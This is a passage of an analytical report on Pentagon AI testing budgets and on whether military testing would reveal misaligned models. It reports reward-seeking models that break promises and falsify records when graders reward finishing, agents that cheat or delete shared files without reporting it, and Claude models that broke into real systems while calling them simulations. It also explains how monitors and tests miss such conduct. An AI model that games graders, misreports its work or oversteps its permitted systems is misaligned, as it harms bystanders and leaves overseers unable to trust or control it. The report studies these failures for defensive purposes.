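Even if GAO had drawn its sample of ten at random, it could give only a rough estimate for all 378 projects. Finding four projects with no requirement that matches the tenets would give a 95% range of 12% to 74% for the share of all such projects, or about 45 to 280 projects. If the true share were 12%, a random sample of ten would include four or more of them only about one time in 40, and if it were 74%, the sample would include four or fewer about as rarely. For the three respondents who were unsure about monitoring, the range is about 7%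 to 65%. Because the sample was not random, the real uncertainty is greater than these ranges show.

Ten cases are a small sample, but four counterexamples would be enough to refute a claim that every AI project had requirements based on the tenets. The cases also help explain why problems arise. For example, a Marine Corps respondent said that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, where many of the riskiest projects run. Others probably face the same obstacle.

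The counts of posts and tasks do not depend on the sample, so they are better evidence about money and staff, but they measure effort rather than results. The 64 tasks differ greatly in importance, and the count of 29 unfinished ones gives a training course the same weight as a testing framework. Other offices may also employ people who do similar work under other job titles.

The survey also came before Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, so the answers cannot show whether that strategy made safeguards weaker.

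The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would. The report was only eight days old by then, but officials had known about the vacancies since at least February.

### Testing beside the rest of the budget

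The Pentagon's spending on research, development and testing is growing quickly, but the test office's share is shrinking. The figures below come from the Pentagon's official budget table, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (Department of War, 2026), and cover only the regular funding Congress approves each year.

| Budget line | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, development, testing and evaluation | $144.9 billion | $218.8 billion | +51% |
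| Prototypes and advanced components | $31.9 billion | $43.5 billion | +36% |
| Applied research | $7.2 billion | $6.1 billion | −15% |
| Basic research | $2.4 billion | $2.1 billion | −9% |
| Army research on drones launched from other vehicles | $32.3 million | $56.0 million | +73% |
| Army research listed under AI and machine learning | $68.2 million | Nothing listed | |
| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | $336.1 million | $112.4 million | −67% |

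Out of every $1,000 in the first row, the test office received about $2.30 in 2026 and would receive about 50 cents in 2027. Both figures come from the same table and exclude one-off money. Including that money would make the drop larger, because the administration also requested $124.9 billion for research and development through a separate budget law, with none of it for the test office.

The Pentagon spends more than 50 cents in every $1,000 on testing. The office's budget pays mainly for independent oversight, while most testing takes place within weapons programmes and at test ranges run by the services, and is paid for from other budget lines. Dividing the office's budget by the Pentagon's AI spending would not give the share of that spending that goes to assurance, because the office also oversees submarines, helicopters and missiles with no AI in them.

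Spending on AI and autonomy is just as hard to add up. A drone's budget covers its engine and airframe as well as its software, and classified programmes account for $58.7 billion of the 2027 request. The three Army research lines for AI are blank for 2027, but the Army may have moved the work to other lines. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) reported a $4.5 billion cut to research. The Pentagon's own research total rises, so the article evidently uses a narrower definition.

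Officials' stated priorities are consistent with the table. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems if Congress refused $350 billion in extra defence money. The Pentagon has offered the test office no such protection. The demand for reliable AI has therefore not brought more money or staff to independent testing. It is unknown whether it has done so inside the weapons programmes.

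Congress has resisted the cuts, with limited success. It gave the office $336.1 million for 2026, only slightly less than the $348.7 million of the year before, although the office had lost most of its civilian posts in between. Congress also used its 2026 defence policy law to tell the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The law set no minimum, and the next request was for a third of the 2026 amount. Congress also demanded a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026.

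The House's 2027 policy bill has a section on the test office's deputy directors, according to the list of contents at Bill Sponsor. Funding is decided in separate bills. The House Appropriations Committee approved one in June. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $92 billion more than the administration's ordinary request. The senators name munitions, drones and missile defence among the areas that need the extra money, but not testing. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have settled the test office's 2027 budget.

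### The case for the cuts

Hegseth's complaint about duplication has some basis. The services run their own operational tests, and the director's office checks their plans and judges the results, so two sets of officials study the same weapon. *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E* describes long-standing complaints from military leaders that the office gets involved too late, takes too long over its reports and is too cautious. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

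But some duplication is deliberate. A service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has an interest in a good test result, so the Pentagon also needs independent checkers. A careful review might have found that the work needed fewer than 126 civilians. The partial recovery from 30 to 45 within months suggests that the first cut was deeper than even the Pentagon could sustain.

The argument for speed is stronger. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would accept more risk in how it buys weapons so that troops would face less in combat, Defense News reported. In other words, giving troops a new weapon that may have faults can be safer than leaving them with an old one that the enemy knows how to beat. GAO's figures support the case for moving faster, since major weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything usable.

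However, GAO attributes much of the delay to unrealistic schedules and immature technology. If a programme is late because its radar doesn't work yet, removing the people who would report this won't fix the radar. The test office also oversees so few fast-track programmes that it is unlikely to be delaying most of them. GAO does think the Pentagon tests weapons too late, but its remedy, recommended in December 2025, was to bring testers in earlier and test repeatedly as the design develops. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

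Supporters of a smaller office can also point out that the services and suppliers know their systems best. This is a serious point for AI, because a company can run its model on a million simulated cases overnight, while a small government office may take weeks to arrange one flight trial. But the lawmakers' letter refers to the services reducing their own testing capabilities too, so the work may not simply move to them. Suppliers also do not always share the information an independent tester needs. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, even a well-staffed test office would struggle to tell whether a supplier's simulations included the cases that matter in war.

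## Whether weapons testing would reveal a misaligned model

More money for testers would reduce misalignment risk only if their methods work on general-purpose models. Those methods depend on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested, an assumption weapons testers seldom need to think about. A missile cannot detect whether it is on a test range or a battlefield, so engineers can fire it on a range and predict what it will do in battle.

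Programmers can write ordinary software to behave differently in tests than in use. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The worry with language models is that training could produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it. A model might recognise tests, learn to satisfy whoever grades it, or learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

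Such behaviour would weaken the 3/n rule, by which n clean trials imply an error rate of at most about 3/n. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in a share m of its real tasks, recognises a test with probability r, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Testers then see misbehaviour in only (1 − r)m of their trials. After n clean trials, the rule implies that (1 − r)m is at most about 3/n, so m is at most about 3/[n(1 − r)]. If the agent recognises nine tests in ten, 300 clean trials rule out only rates above 10%, instead of 1%, and if it recognises every test, they don't rule out any rate. Testers usually don't know r, so they can't calculate the limit on m.

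### Recognising the test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use, and the frontier models scored well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognised tests better, and that the improvement followed a regular curve.

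It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) is the most relevant experiment for weapons, because it put general-purpose models in control of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 6% of the robot episodes and 19% of the episodes that needed only a single response. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not.

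If suspicion caused that difference, a test that always aroused suspicion would understate the unsafe rate by more than a third. But the difference may arise because the most obviously dangerous tasks both look like tests and lead the model to refuse. The researchers found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then poured the liquid anyway.

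Other results also conflict on how much reasoning about tests affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most a small effect on their answers. Safety training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell but awareness of being in a test rose, so some of the improvement may have come from that awareness. The paper concludes that developers should restrict their safety claims to the conditions they tested, much as the Pentagon's principles call for testing within defined uses.

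### Satisfying the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers hope the model learns to do the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts identically to one that learned the task, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

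Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Neither style is better, so a consistent choice suggests whose preference the model follows. The measure is a gap:

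gap = (rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

A large positive gap means the model favours the grader over the other party. The researchers gave the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. They conveyed the preferences through training documents instead of instructions because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

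Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
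|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, which tempted the model to falsify records, gave a similar result. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases, though it did worse with the model trained to please users. Training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average gap from 33 points to 86.

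The o3 versions were not the model OpenAI released, the experiments mainly covered coding, and the evidence for growth was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. Still, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A military buyer's test team is also a grader, so a reward-seeking model could follow every rule the team scores and then break one in service, when nobody was scoring it. The truck-repair software that fixed only the vehicles inspectors would pick has a simple form of the same fault.

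### A goal that fits only the training

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns an unintended goal that fits the training situations as well as the intended one, then pursues it competently where the two differ. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end because it had learned to go right.

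A military version might be an agent that plans supply routes. If every training exercise puts the ambushes on main roads, the agent may learn to avoid main roads instead of ambushes. It will still pass any test that reuses those exercises. This can happen even if the agent can't recognize a test, because the tests resemble its training. That makes the problem easier to find than reward-seeking, since testers can expose it by putting an ambush on a back road. But they have to guess which two goals the training failed to separate, and for a general-purpose model there are very many possible pairs.

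### How often current agents cheat

A simpler measure is how often agents take a forbidden or deceptive shortcut. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, also helped develop the defence-funded attack on chatbots described earlier.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
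|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The margins of error are too wide to rank the best models but narrow enough to separate them from the worst. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

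Testing can therefore reveal a good deal of bad behaviour, since many models cheat even when someone is checking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. The low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra's score alone doesn't show whether the model cheats very little or cheats less when a situation looks like a test.

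Testing agents one at a time can also miss cheating that starts in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. If a headquarters approved a planning agent after testing it alone and then ran 50 copies together, its testers would not have examined how the copies behave as a group.

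### When models took reality for a test

Testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but in 2026 several models behaved badly after mistaking the real world for a test. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find hidden text on a target machine. Its instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

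In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its reasoning.

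Anthropic also replayed the key moments with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the target was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but no more likely to stop. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet made the model abandon its original plan in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so didn't work.

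Anthropic found no hidden goals, coordination or attempts to conceal evidence in these cases. The models pursued their assigned tasks rather than plans of their own, but with reckless disregard for anyone else. The incidents matter for armed forces, which train in simulators, hold exercises on live networks and sometimes feed simulated targets to real equipment. A model that treats harmful actions as acceptable in a simulation is safe only if it can always tell whether it is in one.

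Anthropic's pre-release tests did not detect the problem. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined conflicting signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The version without the extra exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now says that leaving out the extra exercises was a mistake.

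Afterwards Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulator and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The experiment therefore cannot show what they would do if they mistook a real network for a simulation.

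Keeping models from confusing the two would not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, in a separate incident at AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet even though the testers had deliberately given it access.

### Military methods that carry over

Realistic trials are the most promising of the military's methods. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test far less often in simulated deployments than in traditional tests, and almost as rarely as in real use. Operational testing follows the same principle by having ordinary soldiers do ordinary work. For a planning model, testers could use genuine staff requests on a copy of the headquarters network. But small mismatches can still let a model recognise a test, and the gravest situations,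 such as a nuclear alert, are the hardest to stage convincingly.

Military red teams, which look for ways an enemy could make a system fail, are also useful. But to find misalignment, they would have to look for situations in which the model does harm with no enemy involved, such as when it faces an impossible task, ambiguous orders, or conflicting evidence about whether an exercise is real. Anthropic added tests of this kind after the incidents.

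Military services already investigate accidents, and doing the same for incidents involving AI agents would help. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all. This is encouraging about present models, but the collection leaves out any incidents that nobody noticed.

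Independent testers find things that developers overlook. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident only while gathering records for METR. Testers need those records as well as the scores. NIST found cheating by using software to search transcripts of agents at work and having people check each case it flagged. Some agents had looked up the answers, which would have counted as success in the scores. The Pentagon's test office could do similar work if it had full transcripts from suppliers and staff who could read them.

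Backdoor detection transfers less well to misaligned models. A model that behaves badly only outside tests resembles one with a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of a test. But TrojAI's tools searched for compact triggers, such as an image patch or a few words, whereas the signs that a model is not being tested may be spread across many details of its situation.

Interpretability deals more directly with what a model has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the internal activity of six models. In all six, the probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough to warn testers that a model may have noticed the test, but a model that notices a test does not necessarily plan to behave differently in it. Højmark and colleagues also cite an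 Anthropic monitor that found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. But when Anthropic used interpretability tools on the incidents involving Mythos 5 and the internal research model, it got only weak evidence about what the models had recognised.

Limits and shutdown mechanisms can work without anyone knowing the model's goals. Anthropic thinks properly isolating the test environment would have prevented all four incidents, and its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Instructions are a weaker safeguard. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Monitors also need evidence independent of what the model writes. One of Anthropic's would probably have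 missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

The Pentagon's weapons directive already contains two rules that would have helped. The first limits time and area, which for a software agent would mean a deadline and a list of permitted systems, both enforced by the network. The second, about stopping or asking for instructions, would require a working way to do so, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked. Neither rule makes a model corrigible, so a more capable agent might work against the limits, and the protection would then depend on how well engineers had secured them.

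### The reply that most military AI is narrow

A drone's truck-recognition model has no information about graders and cannot distinguish a test from a mission, so the assumption behind weapons testing holds for it. It can still learn to rely on the wrong features, like the pneumonia detector Højmark and colleagues describe, which learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. But testing on varied data is a good defence against such mistakes, and the older testing methods remain sound for most drones and sensors now in service.

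The reply is correct about those systems, but they are too limited to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. General-purpose models might cause one, and the Pentagon already uses them to sort intelligence and suggest targets. They may also come to control weapons, since researchers can now use them to control robots.

The table gives a judgement of how well each group of methods would work against each kind of failure, assuming competent testers with full access to the model.

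| Failure | Realistic trials and opposing teams | Backdoor detection and interpretability | Monitoring, incident reports and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in difficult conditions, such as fog | Caught, if testers try those conditions | Partly caught: can show that the model relies on the wrong features | Partly caught: the first sign may be an accident |
| Planted backdoor | Missed: testers don't know the trigger | Partly caught: detectors work poorly on large models | Partly caught: the first activation may do the damage |
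| Goal that fits only the training | Partly caught: testers must think of a case that separates the two goals | Partly caught: may show what the model responds to, but not its goal | Partly caught: people must check results as well as scores |
| Better behaviour in recognised tests | Partly caught: realistic trials give fewer clues | Partly caught: probes detect recognition, not intent | Partly caught: logs record the bad behaviour after it happens |
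| Reward-seeking | Missed where the grader rewards the intended behaviour: an aligned model gets the same score | Partly caught: probes find some signs of attention to a grader | Partly caught: shows up when the model does harm that its graders overlooked |
| Mistaking reality for a simulation | Partly caught: trials must include conflicting evidence | Partly caught: the evidence from the 2026 incidents was weak | Caught, if the limits do not depend on the model's own judgement |
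| Cheating that spreads between agents | Partly caught: testers must run the agents together | Missed: inspecting one agent leaves out the others' influence | Partly caught: rejecting a cheat does not stop others from copying it |

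## Whether more reliable military AI lowers the total risk

Military testing would catch some of what misaligned models do, and research could improve that testing. This would lower the risk of a catastrophe only if the companies that build frontier models learned what the testing and research found, and if wider use of AI did not cancel the gain. Both conditions depend heavily on what governments require in return for the money they spend.

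### What the state buys and what others get

Economists call a flood barrier a public good because it protects a whole town no matter who pays for it, which gives each resident a reason to let the neighbours pay. Research on reliable military AI is an impure public good, because the state gets better weapons for itself and everyone else may get safer AI. In *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, Cornes and Sandler (1984) worked out how people buy impure public goods.

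Suppose each unit of research costs p. It gives the state β units of benefit in its own weapons, and it gives the whole world γ units of protection against misaligned AI. The state values a unit of weapons benefit at v and a unit of protection at w. It keeps buying research until the last unit is just worth its price:

p = βv + γw

Everyone else values a unit of protection too, at a combined W. For the world as a whole, research should continue until p = β​v + γ(w + W), but the state has no reason to count W. Here are two invented projects that cost $10 million each:

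| Project | Worth to the state in its own weapons | Worth to the state as protection | Worth to everyone else | Does the state pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping drones see trucks in fog | $14 million | Nothing | $1 million | Yes |
| Detecting hidden goals in general-purpose models | $3 million | $4 million | $40 million | No |

The state turns down a project worth $47 million in total and pays for one worth $15 million. It cares about catastrophe because its own citizens would suffer, but a $7 million benefit doesn't justify spending $10 million. Cornes and Sandler prefer to call this "easy riding" rather than "free riding", because most buyers contribute something, but less than they should.

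Buyers neglect the public benefit even more when they can get the private benefit more cheaply another way. *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* analyses this for "green" products, where buyers can often get the same private benefit from a conventional product. Similarly, an army can make a drone predictable by flying it only in clear weather and programming it to stay inside a ten-kilometre square, without anyone learning anything about neural networks. Private insurers would choose in much the same way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that they can't be expected to fund speculative new techniques that have no bearing on their policyholders' existing products.

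The second project's chances improve as armies rely more on general-purpose models. If a headquarters runs planning agents on its classified network, a hidden goal in one of them is a military problem, and the $3 million in the table might become $8 million. The state would then pay for the research out of self-interest. This is probably the best explanation for AI Forge, whose agenda is much closer to alignment research than those of DARPA's earlier programmes.

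Spending by others can also raise a state's own spending. Cornes and Sandler describe how NATO members at first relied on nuclear weapons that deterred attacks on all of them, so an ally tended to spend less when the others spent more. NATO later planned to meet an invasion with conventional forces first, which meant each ally needed its own troops to make the shared deterrent useful. The tendency to spend less should then have weakened or reversed, and a test on nine allies supported that prediction. Alignment research by companies could work like the shared deterrent, because the more methods companies publish, the more an army gains from paying somebody to adapt them.

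### When wider use cancels the gain

In the earlier example of the drone flights, halving the failure rate did not reduce the total number of failures because commanders flew three times as often. With N systems and a failure rate p, the expected number of failures is N × p, so research lowers the total only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the number of systems grows. If research halves the rate, the number of systems must less than double for the total to fall, and if it cuts the rate by 90%, the number must grow less than tenfold. The table applies this rule to an army with 100 autonomous systems, each with a 4% chance of a serious failure in a year, when research halves that chance.

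| Situation | Systems | Failure rate | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| After it, same number of systems | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| After it, twice as many (break-even) | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| After it, three times as many | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| No research, but the army expands anyway | 250 | 4% | 10 |

The last row leads to a different conclusion. If the army would have bought 250 systems anyway, the research caused only the growth from 250 to 300, and it prevented four failures a year. Whether the research lowers the total risk therefore depends on how much of the expansion happens because the systems became more reliable.

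Nobody has measured that for military AI, but much of the current expansion seems to have other causes. The November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent obtained, gives the command the mission of building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. An army with that aim will buy many drones even if they are mediocre.

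The rule also assumes that each failure does as much harm after reliability improves as it did before. Suppose the failure rate halves and commanders respond by removing the operator who used to catch mistakes. If each failure then does twice as much damage, the total expected harm stays the same, even if the military deploys no additional systems.

The number of AI systems an army runs is a poor guide to its risk of catastrophic misalignment. Drones stall or crash more or less independently, but 300 copies of one language model share the same training. If there is a 2% chance that the training produced a dangerous hidden goal, there is a 2% chance that all 300 copies have it and a 98% chance that none do. Running more copies leaves the 2% unchanged but gives them more places to act on the goal, so the total risk depends mostly on what the copies have permission to do.

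### A model of two rivals

The offset calculation assumes a particular reaction from the army. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) tried to derive that reaction from the incentives of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed probability of moving up a level in each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster for both sides, such as an accidental nuclear war. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −e if it loses, where e is a parameter called enmity.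 Because e lies between 0 and 1, a disaster is always worse than defeat.

Safety research can backfire in such a race by making a state willing to choose a more powerful version that is still riskier than the weaker one. Suppose the powerful version wins for certain unless it causes a disaster, which happens with probability d. The weaker version has a 5% chance of disaster, and otherwise the rival wins half the time. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's win as a loss of e (the state's enmity), the expected loss is d for the powerful version and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × e for the weaker one. With mild enmity (e = 0.3), the weaker version's expected loss is about 0.19, so the state picks the powerful version once d falls below 19%. With bitter enmity (e = 0.6), it accepts any d below about 33%.

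| Disaster risk of the powerful version | Choice and resulting risk, mild enmity | Choice and resulting risk, bitter enmity |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, before any research | Weaker version, 5% | Powerful version, 25% |
| 15%, after some progress | Powerful version, 15% | Powerful version, 15% |
| 3%, after a breakthrough | Powerful version, 3% | Powerful version, 3% |

When the rivalry between states is mild, moderate progress in reliability triples the risk, because the state starts using military AI that it had been afraid to use. Only a breakthrough makes everyone safer. In a bitter rivalry, the state was already using the dangerous AI, so any progress in reliability lowers the risk.

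The full model gives the same pattern. In one example with e at 0.3, Stafford and colleagues found that when the powerful version's risk was below about 17%, both states always deployed it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that was behind could hold back, and above 20% the leader could wait as well. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. These thresholds come from numbers chosen to illustrate the model and are not estimates for real weapons. The same pattern held, however, when the researchers added more racers, when a disaster hurt only the state that caused it, and when even the highest level of knowledge was unsafe.

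Trager and other colleagues built a related model of competing companies, which Modeling Cooperation explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*. A company that learns to make its AI safer can keep the same performance and have less risk, or increase performance until the risk returns to its previous level. Competition favours the second option. But a company already close to the highest performance it can afford can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so its systems become safer. Oddly, this implies that safety research may do the most good among the least careful developers.

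The two models differ on how easily total risk can increase. Modeling Cooperation describes an increase as an edge case that is very unlikely in practice, and expects competition mostly to offset the benefit. An increase is easier to produce in Stafford and colleagues' model, probably because a state there chooses between a few distinct versions, whereas a company in the other model can adjust performance a little at a time. Decisions about weapons can be gradual, such as raising a drone's speed by 5%, or all-or-nothing, such as whether to let a machine choose human targets.

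For drones and planning software, the United States and China probably belong in the table's column for bitter rivals. Hegseth's strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, and an army willing to do that will deploy AI with or without better assurance. In nuclear command, by contrast, fear of error is one of the main reasons governments keep machines away from launch decisions. Stafford and colleagues warn that ideas for making automated nuclear command more reliable may lead countries to take greater risks overall. They suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful weapon safe so that states choose it instead.

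Both models leave out a good deal. A better drone or planning model is unlikely to win a rivalry outright, so the temptation to gamble is weaker. Armies also follow rules that they don't revise each time the odds change. A directive that requires a working off switch on every weapon still applies after the weapon gets safer. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly argues that companies do not necessarily choose precautions by comparing the safety each one adds with its cost.

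### The case for expecting a benefit

People who expect military demand to help can point out that armies suffer from their own bad weapons. Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius drone because it kept missing. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, trusts the military to put reliability first. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has explained that the stakes are higher with autonomous weapons because a software fault, unlike a tired gunner's mistake, is repeated in every copy of the weapon. Each copy may go on attacking the wrong targets until somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition, so commanders would not want such a weapon near friendly troops.

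Armies can also pay for work that companies have little reason to do, such as TrojAI's collections of sabotaged models. And they are demanding customers with large budgets. If the Pentagon refused to buy planning agents unless developers could show how the agents behave when they aren't being tested, several companies would try to find out.

The argument is weaker for misaligned planning agents, whose faults commanders may never see. Accidents also don't always slow a military down. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the military was rapidly changing its aircraft. The military accepted these losses because it was fighting a war. Horowitz himself does not rely only on the Pentagon's self-interest. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by legally requiring that a human be central to decisions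 about using force.

### Competitive pressure

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, gave the best-known argument against this optimism in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). The United States seeks superior technology largely to deter its enemies, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. Complex and opaque technologies will lead to accidents and sabotage regardless of anyone's intentions. Rivals also copy them quickly, often with less ambitious safety standards and less money to enforce them. So American progress can increase the danger from other countries' machines even while American ones improve. Danzig expected little help from keeping humans in the loop, and the idea looks no stronger now. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than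 humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Other writers have applied the argument to the most capable systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and shifts people and AI systems from that research to making models more powerful.

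Part of the reply is that competition also penalizes carelessness. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowering safety thresholds to adopt AI faster may itself put the American military at a disadvantage, because adversaries will exploit the flaws. This is plausible, though the harm usually comes after the weapon is in service. The model of two rivals offers a better reply. Competition makes the race more dangerous, but safety research also lowers the risk most reliably under competition, because bitter rivals are already deploying the dangerous versions.

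Danzig did not want the United States to stop developing new technology. He recommended designing it so that people can limit the damage when systems fail, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and helping opponents keep control of their own machines. Few people in a defence ministry have the job of helping opponents, and doing so would mean giving away some of the knowledge that the ministry paid for.

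### Secrecy

A classified method protects only the people cleared to use it, and it may take a long time to reach anyone else. Bellovin (2004), in a talk on the locks on nuclear weapons, mentioned a claim that President Kennedy's order to install them led the National Security Agency to invent public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Much of the internet depends on this technique. Academic researchers published it in 1976, 14 years after Kennedy's order. If the claim is true, civilians had to rediscover a technique that military safety work had already produced.

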